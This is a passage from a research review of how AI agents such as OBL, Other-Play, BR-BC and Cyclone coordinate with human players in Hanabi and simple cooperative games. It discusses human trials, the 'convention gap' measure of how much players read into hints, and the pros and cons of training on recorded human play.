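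This may also explain why SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings in the 2025 trial, when participants in the 2021 study clearly preferred SmartBot. The 2025 paper nevertheless presents its result as agreeing with the earlier study. The less experienced players in 2021 rated the two agents about equally, and the 2025 participants came mostly from a general subject pool. If many of them were new to Hanabi, the two results are compatible.

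### Scores, ratings and seeming human

A team's score depends on the person's skill, the deck and practice, as well as on the agent. Scores in the 2021 study rose between the first set of games and the second, which suggests that people were learning as they played. The first game is therefore a better test of how well an agent does with a complete stranger, but people are also still getting used to the rules and the interface at that point.

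Ratings and preferences measure what it is like to play with the agent. They help predict whether people would choose to use it again, but a person can dislike an agent and still do well with it, as the three players who reached 24 points did. Preferences are also relative, so people who prefer SmartBot to Other-Play may like neither.

Some studies test instead whether people mistake the agent for another person. *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI Teams* (Liang, Proft and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an agent that uses implicature, the meaning that a listener infers from a speaker's choice of what to say. Fukushima and colleagues report that 41% of the people who played with this agent thought it was human, compared with 24% for a baseline agent based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The study collected 246 completed surveys.

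The implicature agent averaged about 15 points with people, close to Other-Play's 15.75, although the two studies used different players and conditions. According to Siu and colleagues, perceived humanness was the only survey question on which Liang and colleagues reported a significant difference. The survey therefore gives no evidence that people trusted the more human-seeming agent more or liked it better. Seeming human also doesn't make a player a good partner, since a beginner who makes typical mistakes will seem human and still lose games.

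Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two questionnaires that separate some of these impressions (*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 2026). One measures how cooperative a partner seems, for example whether it makes its aims clear and responds to the other player. The other measures the feeling of being a team, with separate questions about the partner's contribution and the person's own.

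The study tested the questionnaires with 94 students, extending a 2024 pilot study. Each student played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. The ratings run from 1 to 6.

| What the students rated | Human partner | Piers | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cooperative the partner seemed | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Feeling of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
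| The partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Their own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Piers came close to the human partner, while Rainbow was far behind both. The students rated their own contribution about the same with every partner, so they did not blame themselves when the teamwork felt poor. This might reflect a general tendency to see oneself as cooperative, or the game itself, which leaves players little choice about whether to cooperate.

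After the games, but before filling in the questionnaires, the students learned whether their partner had been a person or an AI. Their attitudes to AI could therefore explain some of the small difference in ratings between the human partner and Piers. This matters less for the difference between Piers and Rainbow, since both are AIs. Attig and colleagues leave it to future studies to establish how the ratings relate to scores and error rates.

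### What applies to OBL

We can't use the results for the other agents to judge how people would fare with OBL, because none of those agents is grounded in the same sense. Other-Play invents its own conventions, and SmartBot uses ones that people already know. The implicature agent relies on its partner to see the intention behind a hint, but a level-1 OBL agent never relies on this. Rainbow trained only with Piers, and agents that train with a single partner often do badly with others. The same caution applies to the hand-written agents Outer, Intentional and Full, whose games with people are covered in the next section.

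Results with proxies and with people agree on one comparison. OBL level 4 scored higher than Other-Play when paired with Clone Bot and with the 2025 proxies, and live participants rated OBL above Other-Play. This is encouraging for the use of proxies, although the proxy results are scores and the human results are opinions.

A proxy cannot show how a person's attitude changes during play. Siu and colleagues (2025) point out that agents trained on human games probably miss the effects of lost trust, which can change how hard people try and what strategy they use. The participant who saw Other-Play throw away his hints began to doubt there was any point in continuing. A proxy would have kept playing the same policy, so a test with proxies could overestimate how well an irritating agent does with people.

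It is also unclear whether experienced players liked OBL, because the main text of the 2025 trial doesn't break down its ratings by experience. In 2021, experienced players objected most to an agent with unfamiliar habits, and OBL has unfamiliar habits too, such as giving very literal hints at level 1.

The trial also cannot show whether people would prefer OBL to an agent trained on human games. Siu and colleagues left out Clone Bot and piKL3, an agent that combines search with a human clone, because their developers had not released the models. When Hu and colleagues tested piKL3 with real players in 2022, they compared it with a best response to a clone and with human experts, but not with OBL.

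## How much do people read into a hint beyond what it says?

Bard and colleagues noted that even beginners read intent into hints. Fukushima and colleagues measured how well the resulting plays turn out. They calculated how often the cards people play would fail if hints carried only their literal content, then subtracted how often those cards actually failed. They call the difference the convention gap. This gap is large when people play with each other and close to zero when OBL level 1 plays with itself.

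### Counting the possible hands

For N played cards, the formula is

convention gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

where pᵢ is the literal failure probability of card i, and yᵢ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it went onto a stack. A positive gap means that the cards failed less often than their literal information predicts. All the gaps below are in percentage points.

Hanabi's deck is small enough to calculate p exactly. A program goes through every hand the player could be holding, given the hints so far and the cards in view, and weights each by the number of ways the unseen cards could form it. The literal failure probability is the share of the total weight from hands in which the played card would fail. The program must consider the whole hand because one card can rule out possibilities for another. For example, if hints have identified one card as the last unseen red 1, no other card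 in the hand can be a red 1.

Suppose a player knows from hints that one of their cards is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. They drew their other cards after those hints and know nothing about them. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. Between their partner's hand and the discard pile, the player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. That leaves eight unseen cards that match the hints: two copies of the blue 4 and one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s would fit on a stack, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position failed only 20% of the time, their gap would be 42.5 percentage points.

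### What a gap can and cannot prove

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold. The shuffle must be fair. The partner's choice of move may depend on the hidden cards only through the move's literal result, as when someone picks one of the player's cards at random and names its color or rank. The player must act only on what the game has shown them.

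In the proof, all the shuffles that fit what the player has seen start out equally likely because the shuffle is fair. Under the condition on the partner, each of them would have led to the partner's moves with the same probability, so they remain equally likely after those moves. The literal failure probability is therefore the true probability, however the player decides which card to play. In a simulation of about 2.06 million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01.

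If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a nonzero gap means the partner's choices depended on the hidden cards in some way beyond what the hint says. The partner and player may share a convention, but a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap, and the player may only have noticed that hinted cards tend to succeed. In one simulation, a program that always played the hinted card reached a gap of +15.5 with such a partner.

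A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because players who play only cards that are certain to succeed have a gap of zero even if their partner's hints contain a lot of extra meaning. The gap cannot exceed the average literal failure probability, so cautious players can have at most a small positive gap.

### People with people

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to recorded games between people, to older games between people and AI agents, and to simulated games among seven rule-based agents.

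| Who played the card | Plays | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with other people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The result for the rule-based agents is weak evidence about what their hints conveyed, because 81.7% of the cards they played were certain to succeed. Four of the seven agents played only such cards.

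People take far more risks, at least judging by what the hints literally say. In the games between people, 65% of the cards played had received exactly one hint. Based on literal information, 41.1% of these would be expected to fail, but only 5.5% did. Another 5% of the cards played had received no hint, and 22.3% of these failed, compared with an expected 68.5%.

People were also good at choosing which risk to take. For each turn when someone played a card, Fukushima and colleagues checked what would have happened if that person had instead played the card in their hand that was safest based on the literal content of the hints. That card would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the card people actually chose. This is hard to explain unless people inferred something from their partners' moves beyond the literal content.

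These players are not typical, however. The games come from hanab.live, so many of the players had probably studied the H-Group conventions. Pairs of low-scoring players had a gap of +21.1, compared with +29.1 for pairs of high-scoring ones, but the low scorers used the same site and may have studied the conventions too. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers sorted players by their scores in these same games, and failed plays lower the score.

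The recorded moves also leave out anything the players may have learned outside the game, such as by chatting, noticing a partner hesitate before a hint, or having seen the same shuffle before. Any of these would break the condition on outside information and probably widen the gap. Fukushima and colleagues acknowledge the problem but cannot estimate its effect from the logs.

### People with three hand-written agents

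The games with AI partners come from a 228-participant study that Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba published in 2017. The study's software chose one of three agents at random for each game.

Outer hints at a playable card if it can, choosing at random from whichever of the card's color and rank it hasn't already given. Otherwise it gives a new fact about a random card. It doesn't consider how the person will respond.

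Intentional first decides whether the person should play, discard or keep each card. It then chooses the hint that it predicts will best bring about those actions, and rejects any hint that it expects to cause a wrong play or discard.

Full chooses its hints in the same way, but it also assumes that the person's hints have a purpose, so it plays a hinted card that might be playable. Outer and Intentional almost never take this risk.

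| Person's partner | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap | Failures if the person had played the literally safest card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 22.5% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 23.0% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 35.8% |

People took about the same literal risk with all three agents but gained much less from it with Outer. Their choices with Outer were hardly better than playing the literally safest card, and the small difference could be due to chance. People seem to have kept treating hints as meaning "play this", even though Outer's hints often didn't mean that. Cards played immediately after a hint failed 30.8% of the time with Outer, compared with 7.6% with Full and 8.3% with Intentional.

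Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possible cards across the person's whole hand than the other agents' hints did, but fewer for the cards they pointed to. Only 43.5% of the cards Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. For a person who treats hints as suggestions, the share of playable cards matters more than the total amount of literal information.

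Some of the literal risk people took was probably carelessness. In about 8% of their plays with the agents, people chose a card with a literal failure probability above 90%, and nearly all of these cards failed. In games between people, fewer than 1% of plays were this risky. Such mistakes raise the predicted and observed failure rates almost equally, so they have little effect on the gap between them, but a high predicted rate is not always a sign that someone read meaning into a hint.

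Two participants made 53% of all the human plays, so the overall averages mostly describe a few people. But leaving those two out changes the gap only from +16.4 to +16.8, and giving every participant equal weight lowers it to +14.6. The differences between agents also appear within individual participants. Among the 22 participants who played at least three games with both Full and Outer, the gap averaged 19.7 higher with Full, and it was higher for every one of them. The gap averaged 18.4 higher with Intentional than with Outer, and it was higher for 20 of 21 participants. The gap did not differ reliably between Full and Intentional.

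These comparisons rule out the possibility that Outer simply got worse players, but not effects of practice, since people could have met the agents in different orders. The gap was already +14.4 on the five preset decks that the study used for participants' first games. The proof doesn't strictly cover those games because the decks were not fresh shuffles, but the result suggests that people didn't need long experience with the agents to do better than literal information predicts.

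Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9, which suggests that its human partners also tended to point to cards they wanted it to play. A larger gap doesn't by itself mean better play, since Full failed on 15.4% of its plays, while Outer and Intentional almost never failed.

### The gap at each OBL level

Fukushima and colleagues also ran the published OBL agents in self-play, with one agent per level and 1,000 games each. The released models include level 5, although the original OBL paper reports results only up to level 4.

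| OBL level | Predicted failures | Observed failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Level 1 behaves much as a grounded agent should under the theory. It takes few literal risks, and its cards fail nearly as often as their literal information predicts. The largest increase comes at level 2, where the agent plays riskier cards but fails less than half as often.

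Level 1 may therefore ignore much of what people mean by their hints, so they have to use extra ones. People may also read an instruction into a hint that level 1 gave only to state a fact, and lose a life by following it.

Games between OBL levels show how the second problem can arise. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, paired level 1 with each higher level. When a level-5 agent played a card immediately after a color hint from level 1, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% after a hint from another level-5 agent. The two levels averaged 19.33 points together, less than the 21.09 that level 1 averaged with itself. Level 1 also gained almost nothing from its partner's richer hints, since the gap on its own plays was only +0.1.

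Level 2 was a better match for level 1. Its cards failed 4.6% of the time after a color hint from level 1, and the pair averaged 21.37 points, slightly more than two level-1 agents. A partner may therefore be able to read a little into level 1's hints without doing harm, but relying on more elaborate conventions can hurt the team.

People might have similar trouble with level 1, but neither paper includes games between people and OBL. Outer is an imperfect comparison because it picks some hints at random, whereas level 1 chooses hints that a literal-minded partner can use. Participants in the 2025 trial by Siu and colleagues also rated the OBL agents highly, so any misunderstandings don't seem to have bothered them much. Calculating the convention gap for the games in that trial would show whether people read too much into level 1's hints.

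### The same gap from different conventions

Level 5's gap of +21.7 is close to that of the low-scoring human pairs, but Level 5 and those pairs may not share conventions. The gap measures how often risky plays succeed, not why the players considered them safe. Two teams could use opposite codes and have the same gap, yet fail badly if they exchanged players.

Fukushima and Puphal therefore compared people and OBL agents in specific situations. They used the same hanab.live games as the earlier paper, then repeated the analysis on the 1,858 two-player games released by Dizdarević and colleagues. The second set had a similar overall gap of +27.6, and its pattern across situations closely matched the first set's (correlation of 0.97). No game appears in both sets, but both come from the same site and community, so the match doesn't show that people outside that community play this way.

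The next table divides the cards that level 5 and people played according to the hints those cards had received. The human figures are from the first set of games.

| Situation | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap | People: share of plays | People: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color hint on the previous turn | 40.4% | +40.3 | 29.0% | +40.9 |
| Rank hint on the previous turn | 24.3% | +11.9 | 24.5% | +20.1 |
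| Earlier hint | 33.7% | +6.4 | 41.1% | +16.8 |
| No hint, newest card | 0.8% | +23.5 | 2.9% | +48.8 |
| No hint, older card | 0.7% | +18.3 | 2.5% | +43.2 |

Level 5 and people both treat a new color hint as a signal to play the card, and they are almost equally successful with it. This signal accounts for 75% of level 5's gap and about 45% of people's, estimated by multiplying the human gap for the signal by the signal's share of plays. People rely more on other kinds of hint. They also use conventions earlier in the game, with a gap of +18.3 in the first five turns compared with +6.8 for level 5.

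The contrast is sharpest in what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, when a player responds to a hint about one card by playing another. After a color hint to a different card, the gap was +61.3 for humans and +13.7 for level 5. In 193 of these human plays, the card played had never received a hint. Based on literal information, 69.6% of those cards would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did.

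This looks like a two-player version of the finesse, in which the partner plays a card from an agreed position in their hand. OBL may never learn this because each level interprets hints as if the level below had given them. If level 1 doesn't hint at one card to get another played, level 2 has no examples from which to learn that meaning, and neither do the levels above. Fukushima and Puphal offer a similar explanation, but they have not tested it.

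They conclude that people and OBL agents are alike in common situations and differ mainly in indirect reference. The evidence for the similarity is weaker than it sounds. They sorted plays into 21 kinds of situation and set aside the 11 in which people had a larger gap than every OBL level, which makes agreement in the other 10 less surprising. In those 10, the average difference between people and OBL fell from 15.9 at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2, with no clear improvement at level 5. In a finer breakdown, people had a larger gap than every level in 16 of 20 categories.

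Indirect reference is also too rare to explain most of the difference. It accounts for about 4% of human plays and roughly 2 of the 26.2 percentage points in the human gap. Cards with an earlier hint contribute about 7 points for people and 2 for level 5. People also seem to get more from hints in many ordinary situations.

Even so, the first steps of OBL seem to bring it closer to human play. Level 1's gap after a new color hint is only +1.0, so level 5 and people share a signal that level 1 lacks. OBL's scores with Clone Bot fit this pattern, since they also improved most between levels 1 and 2.

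### How much the differences matter

A team can score well without the convention that produces a large gap in some situation. Level 5 averages 24.16 points when paired with itself, while the human pairs averaged 18.52, even though they had a larger gap and used indirect reference.

Fukushima and Puphal tested this by stopping two level-5 agents from playing a card right after it received a color hint. Their average score fell by only 2.03 points, because they often played the same card a turn later. When the researchers banned them from ever playing a card that had received only color hints, the average fell by 5.77 points. The agents had not trained under either restriction, so they might have lost less with practice.

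The researchers couldn't run the same test on indirect reference because OBL uses it too rarely. Indirect reference may not be worth many points in itself. The greater risk for a mixed team is that a person expects OBL to respond to a finesse, or reads one into a literal hint from OBL.

Models cloned from human play may also miss these rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained one on 1,700 of the released games. It learned the common signal well, with a gap of +59.9 for playing its newest card immediately after a color hint. For indirect reference after a color hint, its gap was −5.7, with a wide margin of error. It also played its newest card without a hint in the wrong situations, and 95.5% of those plays failed.

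The result for indirect reference is hard to interpret because of the test partner. The clone scored zero in every game with itself, so the researchers paired it with level 5. But level 5 hardly ever uses a hint about one card to get another played, so a person who expected a finesse might also have failed. The researchers also didn't test the finished proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues, which learned from far more games and may have kept more of the rare conventions.

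### Discarding and adapting

The convention gap measures only the cards that people play, not the ones they discard. *Off-Belief Learning* acknowledges that OBL doesn't capture how people discard. According to the paper, people try to make their discards as predictable as possible to help the team cope with uncertainty about what each player believes. If Alice knows which card Bob will discard next, she can save her hint until that card is worth protecting. Otherwise, she may waste hints or lose an important card. An agent could match people well on the convention gap and still discard unpredictably.

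According to the paper, people can also adapt to each other and create new conventions during a game. OBL agents can't, because the base policy they use to interpret moves never changes. If Bob keeps ignoring color hints, a human partner can switch to rank hints or start using color hints for something else. An OBL agent can't infer that Bob follows a different rule.

Neither study of the convention gap measures adaptation within a game. On hanab.live, pairs with only one recorded game together had a gap of +23.6, compared with +26.6 for pairs with at least five. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and even near-strangers had a gap of +22.1. Most of what they understood about each other's hints probably came from the community's shared conventions. A person meeting OBL for the first time has no such conventions for interpreting its hints, so they would have to do most of the adapting themselves.

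## What changes when reasoning starts from recorded human play?

OBL normally starts from a random policy, and adding levels doesn't produce every convention that people use. Fukushima and Puphal tried to reproduce the human pattern of convention gaps with a weighted mixture of OBL's five levels. The mixture explained only 10% of the variation between situations, rising to 58% when they added a fixed 14.3 percentage points wherever the human gap exceeded that of every level. Weighting the data differently gave 41% and 74%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but with either weighting people do not look like a blend of these five levels.

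Level 0, the policy at the bottom of the hierarchy, can be a clone of human players instead of a random policy. A clone of Hanabi players has already learned some of their conventions, such as playing a card after a color hint, unlike a random policy, which has none.

### Partner or author of past moves

The effect of a human level 0 depends on what the agent assumes about it. BR-BC takes one step of k-level reasoning from a human level 0, with the clone as the agent's partner for the whole game. The clone determines both what the partner's earlier moves mean and how the partner will respond to the agent's next move.

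If OBL used a clone of human play as its base policy, the agent would interpret earlier moves as if the clone had made them, but would still expect everyone to follow the new policy from the next move on.

| Method | Assumed author of the partner's past moves | Expected partner from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard OBL, level 1 | A random player | The new policy |
| OBL with a human base | The human clone | The new policy |
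| BR-BC | The human clone | The human clone |

The uniqueness proof in *Off-Belief Learning* covers any base policy, so two teams that start from the same clone and use the same temperature should still get the same agent. However, groundedness is lost because it requires a base policy that ignores private information, and people choose their hints by looking at their partner's cards. The agent's beliefs would therefore include human conventions as well as the literal content of moves.

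This is also why starting from human play is attractive. If people in the records hint at one card to get another played, an OBL agent could learn this meaning at level 1. Agents in a hierarchy that starts from random play may never encounter it.

With a human base, OBL would also guarantee a higher minimum score in self-play, roughly the clone's score instead of a random player's. The guarantee doesn't cover games with people, because they will not switch to the new policy.

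A human base would also make the belief model harder to train. If the clone never makes a certain move, its games contain no evidence about which hidden cards to infer from that move. One version of OBL's training is guaranteed to converge only if the base policy gives every move some chance of being played, and the OBL researchers chose a random base for Hanabi partly because training on varied games produces a better belief model. Adding random moves to the clone's play would help, but each move would then be weaker evidence of what a human means by it.

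A brief search found no published run of OBL on a human base policy, so the behavior of such an agent can only be worked out from the theory. The pet game is small enough to do this by hand.

### How a weak tendency becomes a firm code

The following example is made up, including its figures for human play. The payoffs are the same as before: 10 points for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong one, −5 for showing the pet, 1 if Alice leaves, and 0.5 if Bob leaves.

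Suppose that in the records, the pet is a cat 60% of the time when people light the bulb and a dog 60% of the time when they leave it unlit. People who receive the signal guess "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time after a lit bulb, and the reverse after an unlit one.

If a lit bulb means a cat with probability p, guessing "cat" is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Guessing is worth more than the 0.5 for leaving whenever p is above 52.5%. At 60% the guess is worth 2, so an OBL Bob with this human base guesses "cat" every time he sees a lit bulb. Alice expects her partner to follow the same new policy, so she counts on the signal working every time. Signaling is then worth 10 and showing the pet only 5, so she signals.

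Two such agents would score 10 together, twice as much as two grounded agents, because the human data determines which of the two codes they use. But with a real person who guesses correctly 60% of the time, Alice would average only 2. If the person guesses correctly with probability q, signaling scores 20q − 10 on average, which beats the 5 from showing the pet only when q is above 75%.

A best response to the clone avoids this mistake if the clone samples its moves. The clone then guesses "cat" after 60% of lit bulbs, as people do, so signaling earns Alice only 2 points in training and she learns to show the pet instead. If the clone always makes its most likely move, it guesses "cat" every time the bulb is lit, and Alice learns to signal.

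| How Alice was trained | What she does | Points she expects | Points with the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL with a random base | Shows the pet | 5 | 5 |
| OBL with a human base | Signals | 10 | 2 |
| Best response to a clone that samples | Shows the pet | 5 | 5 |
| Best response to a clone that makes its likeliest move | Signals | 10 | 2 |

In both cases where Alice signals, training has turned a 60% tendency into a code that she treats as fully reliable. Her plan is based on data from people who were partly guessing, but it fails if they ever guess wrong.

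The human base does help when the roles are reversed, so that a person signals and the agent guesses. An OBL Bob with a human base then earns 2 points on average, while a grounded Bob would leave for 0.5. The human base makes the agent better at interpreting people's signals, but also leads it to overestimate how reliably people will interpret its own.

The result is also very sensitive to the data. At a link of 52%, OBL's Bob would leave after a signal, so Alice would show the pet for 5 points. At 53%, he would guess, so she would signal. With a real person who guesses correctly 53% of the time, she would then average 0.6 points, less than she could get by leaving at once. A temperature above zero smooths this jump but doesn't necessarily remove the problem. With a temperature of 1 and a link of 60%, Bob guesses "cat" about 81% of the time, and Alice still expects about 8 points from signaling.

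Uniqueness protects only teams that share a base policy. Two laboratories with different records of human play might find weak links in opposite directions. Each would get the same agent from every training run, but if their agents were paired with each other, they would lose 10 points whenever Alice signaled.

More steps of reasoning strengthen the code. At OBL level 2, Bob assumes that a level-1 Alice lit the bulb, so he is nearly certain that the pet is a cat. K-level reasoning has the same problem one step later. Even if BR-BC trains with a clone that samples, its Bob learns to guess "cat" every time the bulb is lit, because that is the best response to a 60% link. If a new Alice then trains with this Bob, she will signal and expect a reward of 10, because his guesses no longer reflect how uncertain people were.

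Two different populations could also produce the same 60% figure. Each person may guess "cat" 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always guess "cat" and 40% always guess "dog". At a first meeting, Alice's average is 2 either way. Over several games with one person, she could learn that person's habit. She could not learn this from a clone that chooses afresh each time.

Real clones often choose their most likely move, as Clone Bot does. The clone that Hu and colleagues trained in 2022 averaged 19.72 points when paired with itself if it always chose this way, while the human games it learned from averaged 15.88. They attribute the difference to this way of choosing moves. Such a clone plays more consistently than the people it imitates, and an agent that trains with it may come to depend on that consistency.

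### Best responses in play with people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained agents to play Overcooked, a game where two players prepare and deliver dishes together. Their BR-BC agents, which trained with a model of a human partner, worked better with real users than self-play agents did. This shows that a human partner model can help. But self-play is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show that human data is better than a training method designed to avoid private codes.

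*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, an agent that succeeded in Hanabi with far less data. Cyclone won an internal contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory for agents that could play with people they had never met. It averaged 16.5 points with a pool of 21 people.

Cyclone looks one move ahead and scores each option on 12 factors, such as playing a playable card or discarding one the team can spare. It multiplies the probability of each event by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a card is certainly safe to discard and has a 50% chance of being playable. If discarding has a weight of 0.1 and playing has a weight of 1, the options score 0.1 and 0.5, so Cyclone plays the card.

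Kantack first adjusted the weights to match 376 decisions from his own games. The best version matched his move 64.2% of the time. He then used this version as a fixed partner and searched for the weights that scored highest alongside it. The search tried all 81 combinations of three values for each of four weights, kept the best one, and repeated this with other weights until the score stopped improving. This is the same idea as BR-BC, with a simple search in place of deep reinforcement learning.

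The resulting weights show how a best response can adapt to people's imperfect signals. Players often single out a card with a hint to show that it is playable, but they also single out unplayable cards. The version trained with the clone is discouraged from giving such misleading hints by a penalty of 5 for singling out an unplayable card, while the clone has no such penalty. It also relies less on the hints it receives, with a weight of only 1.5 on playing a card that its partner has singled out, compared with 3 for the clone and 5 for a version trained in self-play.

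Cyclone also did more of the discarding. Kantack suggests that this spares human partners from discarding as often, because Cyclone is better at judging which cards the team can lose. Partners who play differently can complement each other in this way.

It's hard to tell how much of Cyclone's success came from the human data. Its designer chose the 12 factors after consulting intermediate players, and several of those factors encode the human habit of singling out cards. Kantack reports no contest result for the same agent with its self-play weights. During development, Cyclone averaged more than 20.1 points with two people, well above its contest average. Two players are too few to explain the drop, but it may mean that early tests with a few people overestimate how well an agent will do.

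The contest doesn't establish how Cyclone compares with OBL either. Kantack reports that Cyclone led an agent labeled 'SAD "off-belief"' by about 4 points, but SAD and OBL are different methods, and he doesn't make clear which one played. He also doesn't state which scoring rule the contest used, so Cyclone's 16.5 is not directly comparable with the 15.75 that people averaged with Other-Play under partial scoring.

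### Modeling what people believe about the agent

BR-BC usually assumes that people follow fixed habits, but they may change their plans when they see what their partner is doing. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, describe a fire that two players can put out only with both a hydrant and an extinguisher. An agent that expects the person to take the nearest tool, the hydrant, will make the longer trip to the extinguisher. If the person can work out what the agent is doing, the agent can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to them.

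The researchers tested this idea in an 8-by-8 grid with four goals, two for the person and two for the agent. The players earned points if they reached goals of the same type, such as two stars. They moved at the same time and could see each other's positions, but couldn't communicate.

To build a human level 0, the researchers told 190 people which goal to reach and recorded their moves. A clone trained on the moves of most of these players predicted 79.0% of moves by players outside its training data, compared with only 44.6% when assuming that people take the shortest path.

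The next level models what a person believes about the agent's goal. It assumes that the person reads the agent's moves as if the level-0 clone had made them:

B(g | moves) ∝ λ(g) × Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g).

Here λ(g) is how likely the person thought goal g was at the start, and π is the clone's probability of making move aᵢ in position sᵢ if it were heading for g. The full formula also includes the chance of each position following from the one before. Because the probabilities multiply across moves, each step towards one goal and away from another shifts the person's belief a little further.

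This method assumes that the clone made the past moves, as OBL with a human base would, but the beliefs based on that assumption belong to a simulated person. The agent trains with this simulated person, so it learns how its own movements will affect its partner's actions.

Yu and colleagues called the agent that trained with this person Belief-AI. They compared it with Behavior-AI, a best response to the level-0 clone, and with three agents that used no human data. The third, Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP), trains a best response to a population that is rewarded for varied play. The table shows team performance in 10,000 simulated games, where higher is better.

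| Simulated human partner | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | Behavior-AI | Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.613 | 0.525 | 0.618 |
| Level-0 clone | 0.490 | 0.578 | 0.593 | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Clone that infers the agent's goal | 0.641 | 0.626 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.768 |

Each simulated partner scored highest when paired with the agent that had trained with that kind of partner. Behavior-AI was the best partner for the clone and the worst for the self-play agent. These simulations therefore cannot show which agent would be best for people, because that depends on which simulated partner people most resemble.

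The researchers then divided 400 people among the five agents, and each person played 30 games after three practice games. Belief-AI, which models both human habits and how people would interpret the agent, did significantly better than all the others. Behavior-AI did significantly better than self-play but did not differ significantly from Fictitious Co-Play, so modeling human habits alone gave no clear advantage over training with a varied population.

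A separate experiment suggests that part of this gain may come from the agent moving in ways that people can easily interpret. Yu and colleagues showed 300 people short paths of four to eight moves and asked which of two goals the player was heading for. When the agent hadn't been trained to make its goal clear, people were right only 55% to 60% of the time, hardly better than chance. Accuracy rose considerably when training rewarded the agent for moves that would lead a modeled person to guess the right goal, and it was highest when the model of that person used the clone instead of assuming shortest paths.

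Clear movement could help even if people don't update their beliefs the way the belief model describes. When people saw randomly selected paths, their inferences were often close to guesses. The clone's accuracy fell to 73.2% in the final experiment, where people chose their own goals.

The result may not carry over to Hanabi either. Players in the grid can watch their partner approach a goal, so one reading of the movement is more natural than another. In Hanabi, a hint about a hidden card can have several conventional meanings, and the hint itself doesn't show which one the partner intends. In the pet game, if Bob is modeled as believing in a 60% link and then making the best guess, he would say "cat" every time, so Alice would learn to signal. Only the test with real people shows that the grid agent avoided this kind of mistake.

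### How a best response exploits its clone

Because the clone never changes during training, the agent can treat it like any other part of the game. It tries different moves, observes how the clone responds, and keeps whatever raises the score. Reinforcement learning rewards these moves even when the clone's response is a quirk of its network that people would not share.

Some of these accidents occur in familiar positions, where the clone has learned a human habit incorrectly. Others occur after the agent makes a move that people almost never make. The records then contain little evidence about the right response, but the network still has to produce one. If a strange hint happens to make the clone play its oldest card, the agent can learn to give that hint whenever the oldest card is playable, and the two will share a code that no person knows. Hu and colleagues warn that such moves may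 confuse people, and that some may abandon their usual play or quit.

They suspect that their own BR-BC agent exploited its clone in this way. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone, 3.47 more than the clone averaged with itself. They also built a stronger human model by adding search, and pairing this model with a best response raised its average by less, from 21.81 with itself to 22.99 at one setting and from 22.66 to 23.34 at another.

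These scores suggest exploitation but don't prove it. A strong player can help a weaker one by legitimate means, as Cyclone did by taking over discards, and the weaker clone left more room for improvement. The test is whether the agent can do as well with a partner it hasn't trained with. In the 2025 challenge, BR-BC kept most of its score when it had learned from the full records but fell behind OBL when it had learned only from the released games. A later section covers its results with real players.

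The agent can also learn bad habits from a clone's errors. The small human clone that Fukushima and Puphal trained often played its newest card at the wrong time, without a hint. A best response to such a clone might use hint tokens to prevent these mistakes, which a competent person wouldn't make. It would also gain nothing from hinting at one card to get another played, because the clone doesn't respond to that convention.

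In their work on k-level reasoning, Cui and colleagues call best responses to human models promising where there is enough data, but they object that this approach does not explain the principles that allow people to coordinate. The objection matters more to a designer who wants to use the method on a task without human records than to one who only wants a good Hanabi partner for people.

### Better clones and anchors

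The usual reply is that these faults come from the cloned model of human play, so a better model would fix them. If the model were perfect and people did not change, a best response to it would be the ideal partner by definition.

More data makes clones more accurate. Fukushima and Puphal also cloned OBL level 5 from 1,858, 5,000 and 20,000 of its games, and the correlation between the clone's convention gaps and the original's rose from 0.84 to 0.92 to 0.97. Their human clone lost conventions that were rare in its training data, even those with a large gap. For example, cards that had never received a hint made up less than 2% of the plays it learned from. Training on many more human games might preserve these conventions, but the researchers did not test this.

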